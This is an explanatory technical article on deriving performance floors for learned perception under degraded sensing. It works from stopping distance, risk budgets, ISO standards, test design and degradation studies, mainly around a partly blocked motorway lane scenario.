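# Setting performance floors for learned perception under degraded sensor inputs

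## What a performance floor is and why degraded sensing needs one

A performance floor is the lowest perception performance that a machine's developers will accept under stated conditions. Below it, the machine must slow down, hand control to a person, or stop. Floors matter most for machines that rely on learned perception, which is software trained on examples to identify objects, positions and free space from camera, lidar (laser scanner) or radar data. Automated cars use learned perception, as do many delivery robots and drones.

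Sensor degradation is any loss of quality in the data that reaches the perception model. Rain, low sun, dirt, a scratched cover and a failing chip all cause it. Some degradation is nearly always present outdoors, so a machine that stopped whenever it occurred would hardly move. Ignoring it entirely would eventually cause a collision. The machine therefore needs a testable numerical limit on how much worse the model's output may get.

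### One encounter, from the lens to the brake

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Much of their account follows a single scenario, "Partially blocked lane". An automated car is driving in a queue when the vehicle ahead steers around an obstacle, revealing a stationary car that stands between two lanes and partly blocks the automated car's lane. If the automated car continues along the middle of its lane, it hits the stationary one. In the example, the car encounters this situation once in every 50 hours of operation. They warn that they chose such figures to explain the method and sacrificed some realism to do so.

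A film of road dirt on the camera's lens scatters some of the light from the stationary car and blocks some more, so the image comes out paler, perhaps with a blank patch, even though nothing inside the camera has broken. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) splits perception into a sensory channel, which carries information from the scene to the sensor data, and the algorithm that interprets the data. Dirt acts on the channel and does harm in two ways. First, some information about the car never arrives, and no model can recover it. Second, the image looks unlike those the model was trained on, so the model can misinterpret it even where a person would still make out the car. Retraining on dirty images may fix the second problem but not the first.

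For each image, the detector returns either a box around the car with a confidence score or nothing. Because a single image can produce a false alarm, later software waits for several detections before it acts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a camera system that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs. The system collects the results for 12 images and confirms a sign only when enough of them contain a detection. A dirty lens that makes the detector miss the car in every third image may therefore only delay confirmation, while the vehicle keeps moving.

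The braking decision comes next. In the BMW example, camera, lidar and radar each feed a separate channel, which checks whether the obstacle has come within a safety distance that grows with speed. The car brakes hard when at least two of the three channels request it. At this stage, the effect of the dirt can be measured in metres of road. Werling and colleagues therefore judge each channel by its detection distance, the distance at which it first reports the obstacle with a position and speed accurate enough to act on. They record the distance rather than a pass or fail because braking after a late detection can still greatly reduce the speed of a collision.

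How far away a car must detect an object depends on how much road it needs to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a road test at 25 mph (40 km/h) in which a person partly hid a stop sign. The car needed 19 m to stop, and the detector failed to establish the sign's presence in time. Mud on a lens can cause the same failure, because it also reduces the information available to the detector and can delay detection until too little road is left.

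### What the floor fixes

For the stationary car, a floor might require the camera channel to detect the car at least *d* metres away in all but a fraction *p* of encounters, at speeds up to *v* and with lens dirt up to level *L*. The floor applies only to perception, and engineers can specify it before the detector exists. Three other numbers are often mistaken for a floor.

Benchmark accuracy is an average over a whole test set, which makes it a poor measure of danger. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, consider a car travelling at 30 km/h. The usual scores count a pedestrian missed at 500 m the same as one missed directly in front of the bumper, and counting the distant miss equally makes the detector look worse than it is. Standard scores can also make a detector look better than it is. *EPSM* (2025),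 which proposes a safety score for perception, includes an illustrative scenario in which the detector misses a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 images.

A summary score can even improve while conditions get worse. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran a lidar car detector on recordings from clear weather and from rain. Their summary score, which measured how well the detector's uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones, rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. But the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepted rose from 9% to 17%. The rain data came from only 24 recordings, which also differed from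 the clear ones in place and traffic, so the change can't be attributed to rain alone. The cause hardly matters for choosing a floor, because anyone watching only the summary score would have missed the increase in wrong detections.

Unlike a performance floor, the risk budget is the rate of harm that society or the manufacturer accepts for the whole machine. In the BMW example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated system has to stay below that rate by a safety factor. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria like this one, which need data from the vehicle's actual operation, from "scenario-based" criteria, which limit the risk in a particular type of scenario. Both are expressed in terms of injuries and don't include detection distance. Two cars with the same budget can need quite different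 floors if one brakes harder, drives more slowly or has a second sensor to fall back on.

A floor also differs from the alarm level of a runtime monitor, which is software that estimates during operation whether sensor data or perception has become too poor. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) traces the call for such monitoring to SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. An alarm level is a setting on the monitor, in whatever units the monitor uses. Patel and Jung distinguish this setting from the requirement. Their requirement limits the share of wrong detections, and they adjust a threshold on the detector's uncertainty to meet it. A threshold can meet the requirement and still be useless. When a threshold carried over from one condition to another still kept wrong detections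 within 1%, it did so by discarding at least 71% of the correct ones. The BMW example assumes that monitors detect extreme weather and failed components and then stop the car or return control to the driver, but defining where "extreme" begins requires a floor.

### Why a floor cannot demand certainty

Werling and colleagues consider an ordinary-looking engineering requirement that a system detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error along the road of at most 1 m. They argue that no current perception system can satisfy it with "probability 1". Intensive testing will always turn up violations, and although developers can make these rarer, they can never be sure how the system will handle the next new combination of light, clothing, weather and background.

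One might suppose that the trained model behaves randomly. It doesn't. As Pai explains, a model that has stopped learning is deterministic: the same image gives the same answer, right or wrong, every time. Chance comes in with the world, which decides what images turn up. Pai's definition of the failure probability makes this plain:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Here wrong(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct, and P(x) is how often x occurs. Dirt on the lens changes P(x), so the failure probability changes even though the model stays the same.

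A floor needs stated conditions as well as a probability. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a detector misses a stationary car in 1 of 1,000 encounters with a clean lens and in 1 of 20 with a dirty one, and that the lens is dirty in 2% of encounters. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198, about 1 in 500. This detector would meet a floor that allows 1 miss in 200 encounters and states no conditions, although with a dirty lens it misses ten times as often as the floor allows. Patel and Jung state the general rule that, for conditions such as weather, the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition and can't exceed the worst of them. A detector that meets the limit in every condition therefore meets it under any mix, but only if the test recordings for each condition resemble what the machine will encounter there.

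Any such probability combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is random variation, such as whether a stationary car appears behind the next lorry or how dirty the lens is at that moment. Collecting data does not reduce this variation. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the detector's exact miss rate at a given level of dirt, and testing can reduce it. Werling and colleagues imagine a sensor that misses nobody in 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters. They calculate its miss probability by adding one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives 1 in 1,002 rather than zero. A sensor with two misses gets 3 in 1,002. After 10,000 encounters without a miss, the same rule would give 1 in 10,002, even though the sensor had not improved.

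The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If a detector falls short of its floor because too few tests support the estimate, more tests may bring it up to the floor. If it falls short because it misses too many cars, the remedy is a better detector, another sensor or a lower speed. The authors add that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate, and that the risk calculation doesn't depend on separating them because both enter the same estimate.

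A usable floor therefore specifies a distance or an error, a probability, and the conditions under which they apply. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) combines the distance and the probability into one measure: the greatest distance at which a detection score still exceeds a threshold with a chosen probability. In 2019, Czarnecki and Salay had similarly asked for a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing.

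### What the standards ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to road vehicles. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software. As Werling and colleagues describe it, engineers list the hazards, rate each by how often the situation arises, how well people can control it and how badly it can end, and use these ratings to set an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, which works for a short circuit or a software bug but not for a detector that will always miss some people. The standard also assumes that the specified behaviour is safe, so the analysis includes potholes only if the specification already requires the car to cope with them.

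ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the hazards that remain when nothing has failed. These come from gaps in the specification or performance shortfalls in the components, while ISO 26262 covers faults. A dirty lens on a working camera seems to fall under ISO 21448, and dead pixels on the same camera under ISO 26262. The detector gets poor data either way, so a performance floor for degraded sensing has to cover both cases. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

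ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components in vehicles. According to Patel and Jung, one of its rules applies directly to bad weather and dirt: if an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, its developers must identify the case and report it to the people building the surrounding system. In February 2026, ISO listed this document for revision too.

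Werling and colleagues at BMW write that for Level 3 and above, where the driver may look away, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk criterion down into component performance that engineers can verify, but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes this has already been done. They propose their own framework to fill this gap, which gives them a reason to stress it, but others have found similar problems. Patel and Jung note that ISO 21448 uses the phrase "performance targets" without defining it. In aviation, Pai finds that current guidance does not clarify how requirements on a trained component should follow from a safety objective for the aircraft.

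The complaint is slightly too broad, though. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) shows that Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 provides a way to get from an accepted rate of harm to an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake. The remaining work is to turn that rate into a perception requirement, such as how far away the system must detect a stationary car with a given amount of dirt on the lens.

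### The order of work

1. Choose the error to measure and the kinds of degradation to test.
2. Set the floor, whether from stopping distance and the risk budget, from expert judgement, or from human vision or an existing rule.
3. Design an experiment that varies the degradations, and run it.
4. Fit a response model, an equation that predicts the measured performance from the conditions.
5. Compare the prediction and its uncertainty with the floor, and read off the conditions in which performance drops below it.
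6. Enforce the limit in operation.

The floor is set before testing because it depends on brakes, speeds and accepted risk, which test results don't change. An engineer who already knows that the detector manages 38 m through a dirty lens may find reasons to accept a floor of 35 m. Lowering the floor to fit the result overstates how well the system will do on the road. Willers and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which developers keep training a network until it reaches its goals on the test data. This tunes the network to those data, so the result again overstates its performance on the road.

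Patel and Jung, for example, fixed their limits (1%, 0.1% and 0.01% wrong detections), the error probability and the conditions before computing any outcome, and recorded them with a date in version control. They also wrote down their predictions and what would count as a failure of each. Later they added an analysis that treated whole recordings, rather than single images, as the independent units. This reduced the number of comparisons with a definite answer from 168 of 240 to 5. They disclosed the order of events, so readers can tell which analyses were planned and which was added later.

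A floor set in advance can still change for legitimate reasons. Werling and colleagues expect the share of the risk budget reserved for one scenario to shift during development, as the real system turns out weaker in some situations and stronger in others. The total budget stays fixed, so anyone who relaxes the floor for the partly blocked lane has to reduce the risk allowed elsewhere by the same amount.

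## Choosing the error measure and the degradations to test

An experiment on degraded sensing measures one quantity, the response, while varying several conditions, the factors. Engineers must later be able to compare the response with a floor, and the factors determine which kinds of bad data the floor covers. Detector developers already have several scores that could serve as the response for the stationary car blocking part of the lane, but most are poorly suited to this purpose.

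### Which error to measure

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual benchmark score for object detectors. To compute it, an evaluator first decides which of the detector's boxes are correct, usually by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, so the detector finds more real objects but also raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off across thresholds in one number, and mAP averages it over the object classes. A car on the road, though, runs its detector at a single threshold, and its safety depends on when the box appears.

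Miss rate is the share of opportunities on which the detector fails to report the object, so it depends on what counts as an opportunity. In an invented example, an automated car approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h with a camera that takes 10 images a second. It covers about 1.7 m between images and takes 60 of them over the last 100 m. In 95 of 100 approaches, detector A finds the stationary car in every image. In the other five it finds nothing until the last 15 m and misses 51 images each time, for a total of 255 misses in 6,000 images, or 4.3%. Detector B misses only the first two or three images of every approach, for the same total of 255. The two detectors have the same miss rate per image, but B always reports the stationary car by the time it is 95 m away, while A reports it too late to stop in five of the 100 approaches.

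Counting misses per encounter would separate A from B, but it reduces each encounter to a pass or a fail, which is why Werling and colleagues at BMW record the detection distance instead. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 26 m to stop. It hits an obstacle at 12 km/h if it detects it at 25 m, and at 57 km/h if it detects it at 10 m. A pass/fail score treats both as the same failure. It also hides worsening performance when the car still detects every obstacle in time. If detection distance falls from 60 m to 48 m to 37 m as the lens gets dirtier, a 26 m cut-off gives three passes.

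A less obvious weakness of position and velocity errors is that they can be measured only for objects the sensor has reported. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) coated radars with various materials for the US Department of Transportation. The coatings changed the strength of the reflections more than the measured position, and the weaker signal could delay detection. On one short-range radar, the mean position error fell as a coating of body filler and metal mesh got heavier, so the radar would seem to have improved if judged by position error alone. The researchers suspect that in such cases the coating filtered out faint reflections and left only the strongest ones.

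| Measure | What it captures | Weakness under degradation |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | Correct and false boxes at all thresholds | Counts misses at 200 m and 20 m alike |
| Miss rate per image | How often the detector finds nothing | Averages away a few very late detections |
| Miss rate per encounter | How often detection comes too late | Doesn't show how late |
| Position and velocity error | Accuracy of reported objects | Has no value for unreported objects |
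| Detection distance | Road left when a usable report arrives | Ignores false alarms; has no value for a complete miss |

Detection distance is the best response for the stationary car, but a detector that reported a car everywhere would score very well on it. The experimenters should therefore fix the confidence threshold before testing and also count false alarms. They should also record every approach in which the detector never reports the car. These runs have no detection distance, but dropping them would remove the worst results from the data. Position and velocity error are still useful as limits that a report must meet before it counts as a detection.

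### A distance for a detector that flickers

At long range, a detector may find the car in one image, lose it in the next and find it again, which leaves the detection distance unclear. *Perception Characteristics Distance* deals with this by modelling both the average quality of the detections and their scatter. Its measure, the PCD, takes six steps:

1. For each image, record the true distance *x* and a score *y*, which is the IoU of the best box multiplied by the detector's confidence in it.
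2. Fit a smooth curve through the scores. This gives the mean score μ at each distance.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter of the scores changes significantly. Split the data at the first change found, then search each part again until the test finds no more.
4. Calculate the standard deviation σ of the scores within each stretch between two changes.
5. Assume that scores at a given distance follow a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that a score exceeds a chosen minimum.
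6. Take the greatest distance at which that probability is higher than a chosen level.

In symbols, PCD = max{*x* : P(*y* > *y*min) > *p*min}. Suppose the minimum score is 0.5 and the required probability is 90%. If the scores at 60 m have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15, 79% of them exceed the minimum, so 60 m doesn't qualify. If the scores at 45 m have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12, 95% exceed it, so 45 m qualifies.

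The required probability determines how scatter in the scores affects the PCD. At 50%, which the paper uses for its example of a safe operating envelope, scatter has no effect, because half of a normal distribution always lies above its mean. Below 50%, more scatter makes the PCD longer, because erratic scores sometimes exceed the minimum. The paper suggests levels of 10% to 30% for emergency braking, where an early but doubtful detection may be useful. A floor should be based on a distance at which the detector nearly always works, which requires a level far above 50%. At such levels, the normal distribution is a less reliable assumption, because the scores can't go below 0 or above 1.

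The rain data come from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test site where towers spray artificial rain on the track. A car with sensors recorded 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 m to 250 m. The researchers ran existing detectors on these images without training them further. The table gives the PCD in metres for the saloon, averaged over many combinations of minimum score and required probability.

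| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best detector on a clear day lost 45% of its distance in daytime rain and nearly all of it on a rainy night, while the worst on a clear day became the best on a rainy night. Clear-weather results are evidently a poor guide to which detector will work well in worse conditions. The researchers recorded no clear night, so the night results can't separate the effects of darkness and rain. The amount of rain is also uncertain, because the main text gives 64 mm/h and the supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h.

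The paper overstates its case when it claims that conventional scores fail to reflect such differences. Average precision also fell steeply in its results, and the two kinds of score broadly agreed in 11 of the 16 experiments. They disagreed on the saloon on a rainy night, where DyHead had the higher average precision (0.362 against GLIP's 0.288, counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5) but GLIP's average PCD was 16 m longer. PCD's larger advantage is probably that it is measured in metres, which engineers can compare with a stopping distance. The figures in the table don't yet allow that comparison, because they average over lenient thresholds as well as strict ones. Small differences in average PCD may also be unreliable. GLIP's average for the pedestrian dummy rose from 27.4 m to 34.5 m in daytime rain, and rain is unlikely to have improved detection.

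### Listing what can go wrong with the data

A parameter diagram, a cause-and-effect chart from reliability engineering, helps engineers find degradations beyond the rain, fog and dirt they tend to list from memory. It covers five sources: differences between manufactured units, change over time, usage, the environment, and interaction with other systems. *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, 2020) applies this diagram to lidar and identifies 16 "noise factors", including worn mechanical parts, an unstable clock, lens damage and interference from other lidars. Its table also shows which part of the measurement each factor disturbs. For instance, bad mounting changes the angle at which the laser fires, and mud on the lens weakens the returning light and can shift the measured points.

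*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* applied the method to cameras and found 30 noise factors. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's catalogue starts from the physics of each sensor. The association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* sorts perception disturbances by whether they arise in the vehicle and its sensor, in the surroundings or in the object to be detected. Including the object makes sense because a black car reflects little laser light, even when the lidar is clean.

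The catalogues also give a reason to test factors together. Chan simulated rain of 7 mm/h and a blockage of five of a lidar's 32 beams. With either one alone, a program that groups laser points into objects still found groups where the nearby vehicles stood, though they were often badly distorted. With both, most objects disappeared or became unrecognisable, even at 5 to 10 m. This was one simulated scan, with settings chosen to make the effects large. Similarly, the camera study found that the loss from an obstruction combined with windscreen distortion was not simply the sum of the separate losses. Tests that vary one factor at a time can't find this effect, which statisticians call an interaction.

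Even a long list will miss conditions that nobody thought of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for them in recorded drives. Experts draw a network of causal links, such as "heavy occlusion makes the lidar miss more objects", and a program learns the probabilities from data. The program then picks out scenes that would be surprisingly rare if the network were right. The experts inspect only those scenes and may propose a new cause, such as dense traffic. If adding it leaves fewer surprising scenes, they have reason to keep it. They still make the final decision, because a surprising scene can also come from chance or a labelling mistake.

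### From a list to a requirement

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to turn the camera catalogue into requirements. They give each relevant factor a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", then list the possible combinations within each of the five groups and remove those that make no sense. They attach a performance requirement to each remaining combination. In their example, the detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct positions from 50 m away, under all the conditions in a given combination.

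This gives a floor the "stated conditions" it needs, and anyone can check which rows still lack a requirement. However, the example has no probability, so it requires the certainty that BMW's developers consider impossible. The number of situations is also a problem, because the five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, and taking one row from each gives more than 80 million combinations. The proposal leaves the choice of which situations to test first to future work, and its expert judgements are illustrations, not results from an actual consultation.

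Shahbeigi and colleagues omit factors that only slow the camera's frame rate or make it drop images, because these don't alter the content of an image. That exclusion would also be a mistake for the stationary car, because these factors change the distance at which it is detected. At 60 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.7 m in every tenth of a second without an image.

### Giving severity a unit

The York proposal defines a "low" lens scratch as one that perception can tolerate and a "high" one as one that impairs detection. An experiment with those levels would be circular, because "high" scratches impair detection by definition. The levels need to be based on a quantity that someone can measure without running the detector.

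Words like "heavy" don't put rain on a common scale. Chan describes 7 mm/h as heavy rain, while the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* uses the word for 20 mm/h. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated rain at 50, 100 and 200 mm/h, so their mildest level is about seven times Chan's heavy rain. All three give rates in millimetres per hour, so readers can compare their results on one scale. If they had reported only "level 1" or "level 3", a detector that coped with one study's rain might wrongly seem safe in another's.

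For fog, the unit also lets an engineer estimate conditions between the tested levels and compare them with a visibility reading on the road. The share of light that remains after a distance *d* is e^(−β*d*), where β measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. Wang and colleagues used β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibility of 600, 300 and 150 m. At 50 m, 78%, 61% and 37% of the light from the stationary car would reach the lens without being scattered or absorbed.

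Many of their 19 degradations have no such unit. They set blur and some kinds of electronic noise by a software package's preset levels 1, 3 and 5, and chose droplets on the lens from masks numbered 2, 3 and 4. The networks they tested performed worst under droplets and one of the preset kinds of noise, Gaussian noise (random variation in pixel brightness). A car's developers would most want to turn these results into an operating limit, but they can't, because nobody can look at a wet lens and tell whether it is at level 3. Developers could start by measuring the share of the lens area covered, ideally with the typical droplet size, since many small drops and one large one can cover the same area. Wang and colleagues sort darkness into "low", "night" and "extreme" light by how the picture looks, although the light falling on a surface can be measured in lux.

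A physical unit can still be the wrong measure of degradation. Stowe and colleagues graded samples of shellac, a clear varnish, by the number of coats (3, 6 or 12). On one vehicle, the 12-coat sample caused fewer lane-detection errors than the thinner ones, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles. The camera's view depended on how much each sample bent and scattered light, which the number of coats did not measure.

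### What the US study measured

Stowe and colleagues studied lasting damage and build-up on driver-assistance sensors, and left out rain and lighting because these are temporary. They collected candidate degradations from publications, industry interviews and damaged cars, tried extreme versions on stationary sensors, and kept five for cameras and lidar and five for radar. The camera and lidar degradations were sandblasting (for pitting and scratches), clear sealant (for tree sap), shellac, tint and the film that plastics give off inside a car. The radar coatings were asphalt, epoxy, steel-filled epoxy, spruce needles, and body filler over metal mesh, which imitates a bad bumper repair. They tested each at three or more levels, such as 1, 5 or 10 passes of sandblasting and 1.6, 3.2 or 4.8 mm of epoxy.

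The component tests used sensors mounted on the roof of a car, which drove towards, behind and past a second car, the target, with satellite positioning as the reference. At about 13 m, the heaviest sandblasting cut a 128-beam lidar's point count on the target car from 2,050 to 62. The heaviest sealant cut another lidar's count from 666 to 425. More sealant didn't always reduce the count further. In a separate comparison, the second lidar returned 495 points without sealant and 428, 454 and 303 at the low, medium and high levels. The camera's maximum detection range hardly changed under most coatings, but with shellac at any level the camera failed to identify the target car in three of the four manoeuvres.

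These losses come mostly from the sensors. The researchers used the target's known position to select its lidar points, but a detector on the road doesn't have that information. They also dropped the pedestrian target after the early tests because it returned so little lidar light, so the results can't support a floor for detecting people.

In the vehicle tests, three production cars with coated radar and clear cameras drove at 40 km/h towards a soft dummy car. Two gave a collision warning and braked under all 15 coatings. The third did neither under 6 of the 14 tested on it, including the thinnest layer of steel-filled epoxy. With the thickest layer, it took about three more test runs, or 15 minutes, to display a fault. Because the scoring was pass/fail, we can't tell how close the two successful cars came to failing. In the lane-keeping tests, which had only one run per condition, one car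 missed the left lane marking about 60% of the time with its camera uncoated. Without that uncoated run, the researchers might have blamed the coatings for all of its errors.

### A factor table for the blocked lane

For the stationary car, the response is the distance in metres at which the camera channel detects it, with complete misses and false alarms recorded separately. The car ahead should pull aside while the stationary car is still well beyond the detector's range. Otherwise, the detection distance may depend on when the stationary car comes into view rather than on the lens. The stationary car's type and colour stay the same throughout, so the result applies only to similar cars.

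The table has at least one factor from each of the five groups in the parameter diagram. The rain levels match those in the Smart Roads supplement, and the other levels are illustrative. Testing every combination would take 324 conditions before repeats, so the experiment will have to use a subset of them.

| Factor | Group | Unit | Levels | How to set or check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | Usage | % of lens area covered | 0, 10, 30 | Photograph the lens against a bright panel |
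| Clouding of the lens cover | Change over time | % of transmitted light scattered | 0, 5, 20 | Measure sample covers with a haze meter |
| Rain | Environment | mm/h | 0, 20, 40 | Rain towers and a laser rain gauge |
| Light | Environment | lux at the stationary car, headlights off | 10,000, 20, under 1 | Lux meter |
| Camera misalignment | Unit-to-unit difference | degrees from correct aim | 0, 1 | Adjustable mount |
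| Lost images | System interaction | % of images dropped | 0, 20 | Delete images at random before detection |

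## Deriving the floor from stopping distance and accepted risk

To set the floor for the stationary car, we need the detection distance *d* and the allowed fraction of failures *p*. Braking physics gives *d* for any chosen speed. The risk budget gives *p*, but the derivation takes more steps because a late detection can lead to a fatal collision, a mild one or none at all.

### The distance needed to stop

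To stop before it reaches an obstacle, a car needs a detection distance of at least

*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vT* + *m*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its deceleration, *T* is the delay between the detector's report and the start of braking, and *m* is a margin for errors. Werling and colleagues use a formula of this form to decide when each sensor channel in the BMW example should request braking, with a deceleration of 7 m/s². They give no figures for the delay or the margin, so the table uses assumed values of 0.5 s and 1 m.

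| Speed | Braking | Delay | Margin | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 20.6 m | 8.5 m | 1 m | 30.1 m |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 10.3 m | 6.0 m | 1 m | 17.3 m |
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 4.6 m | 4.0 m | 1 m | 9.6 m |

The 26 m in the previous section was shorter mainly because it is based on harder braking and no margin. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 8 m/s needs less than a third of the detection distance. Engineers can also solve the formula for the maximum safe speed. If a dirty camera detects the stationary car only from 20 m, the approaching car can still stop in time at up to 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

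Rain shortens the detection distance and also increases the required distance by making the road slippery. Werling and colleagues warn that treating the two effects as unrelated can underestimate the risk. If the wet road allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the required distance at 17 m/s rises from 30 m to 46 m.

Engineers also have to agree on when the delay begins. Suppose the software waits 0.3 s after the first detection to confirm it. If the test records the distance at first detection, the delay has to include those 0.3 s, which add 5 m at 17 m/s. If it records the distance at confirmation, that distance already accounts for the wait.

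### Keeping a robot away from a person

A person may walk towards an industrial robot while it is stopping, so the required distance has to cover both movements. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, calls this the protective separation distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates material from that specification. The distance is the sum of six terms, one of which is the uncertainty in the person's measured position. The table gives the other five for illustrative figures: a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s, and a robot that takes 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s and 0.15 s from 0.5 m/s.

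| Term | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 0.80 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Reach of an arm the sensor hasn't yet detected | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainty in the robot's own position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Total before sensor uncertainty | 2.02 m | 1.57 m |

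Suppose people regularly walk past the robot at a distance of 2.3 m, and the factory doesn't want it to stop each time. The sensor's position uncertainty can then be at most 0.28 m at full speed and 0.73 m at half speed. This is a performance floor in metres of position error, and a robot with a dirty sensor can meet it by slowing down, just as the car can.

The sum applies only if the sensor has detected the person. If dust on a lidar cover hides someone completely, the uncertainty term has no measured position to apply to, so the robot also needs a limit on missed detections.

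### From a risk budget to an allowed failure rate

For short-lived hazards like the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of injury as a product:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The car meets a partly blocked lane 0.02 times an hour. If it doesn't react, it always collides, and 1 in 10 such collisions is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 fatal collisions an hour. The example allocates 10⁻⁹ fatal collisions an hour to this scenario, so the car may fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or 1 in 2 million.

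The same product can show that a hazard needs no floor. The paper estimates that a tree falls between the automated car and the vehicle ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Even if the car never reacts and 1 in 10 of the collisions causes severe injury, the rate of severe injury is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. The developers in the example accept this risk and set no requirement for detecting falling trees.

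### Simulating collision speed and injury

The limit of 1 in 2 million assumes every failure is complete. To account for late detections, BMW's method simulates the encounter many times. Each run draws the car's speed and the stationary vehicle's position and angle from distributions fitted to fleet data. It then draws a detection distance for each of the three sensor channels from models fitted to track tests.

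Suppose that in one run the car approaches at 17 m/s, and the radar detects the obstacle at 34 m, the camera at 24 m and the lidar at 12 m (the figures are invented). The radar channel requests braking only when the car is within its safety distance of 30.1 m. The system needs two requests, so it acts when the camera channel makes the second one at 24 m. The car covers 8.5 m during the delay, and an assumed control error takes another 0.5 m, leaving 15 m for braking. The impact speed is √(17² − 2 × 7 × 15) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

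The simulation next calculates how much the collision changes each vehicle's speed, which depends on their masses. If a 2-tonne automated car hits a 1.5-tonne car at 8.9 m/s, the automated car's speed changes by 3.8 m/s. If it hits a 14-tonne lorry at the same speed, the change is 7.8 m/s. Injury curves based on past accidents convert these changes into the probability that someone in either vehicle is badly hurt.

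How much a dirty camera lens raises the impact speed depends on the other sensors. If dirt cuts the camera's distance to 20 m, the impact speed rises to 42 km/h. If the distance falls below 12 m, the lidar makes the second request instead, and the impact speed stays at 57 km/h however much dirtier the lens gets.

Over 100,000 runs, the example gives a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000 encounters, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 6.7. At 0.02 encounters an hour, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour. The limit for the whole system is the corresponding rate for human drivers, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The rate from this one scenario is about 7.5 times that limit, though the paper describes the excess as an order of magnitude.

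Plots of the simulated encounters showed that the car's initial speed affected the risk most. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed more road to stop. Better control accuracy would have made little difference. The developers in the example decided against confirming detections sooner, which would have caused more false braking, and against lowering the top speed, which would have made the system available too rarely.

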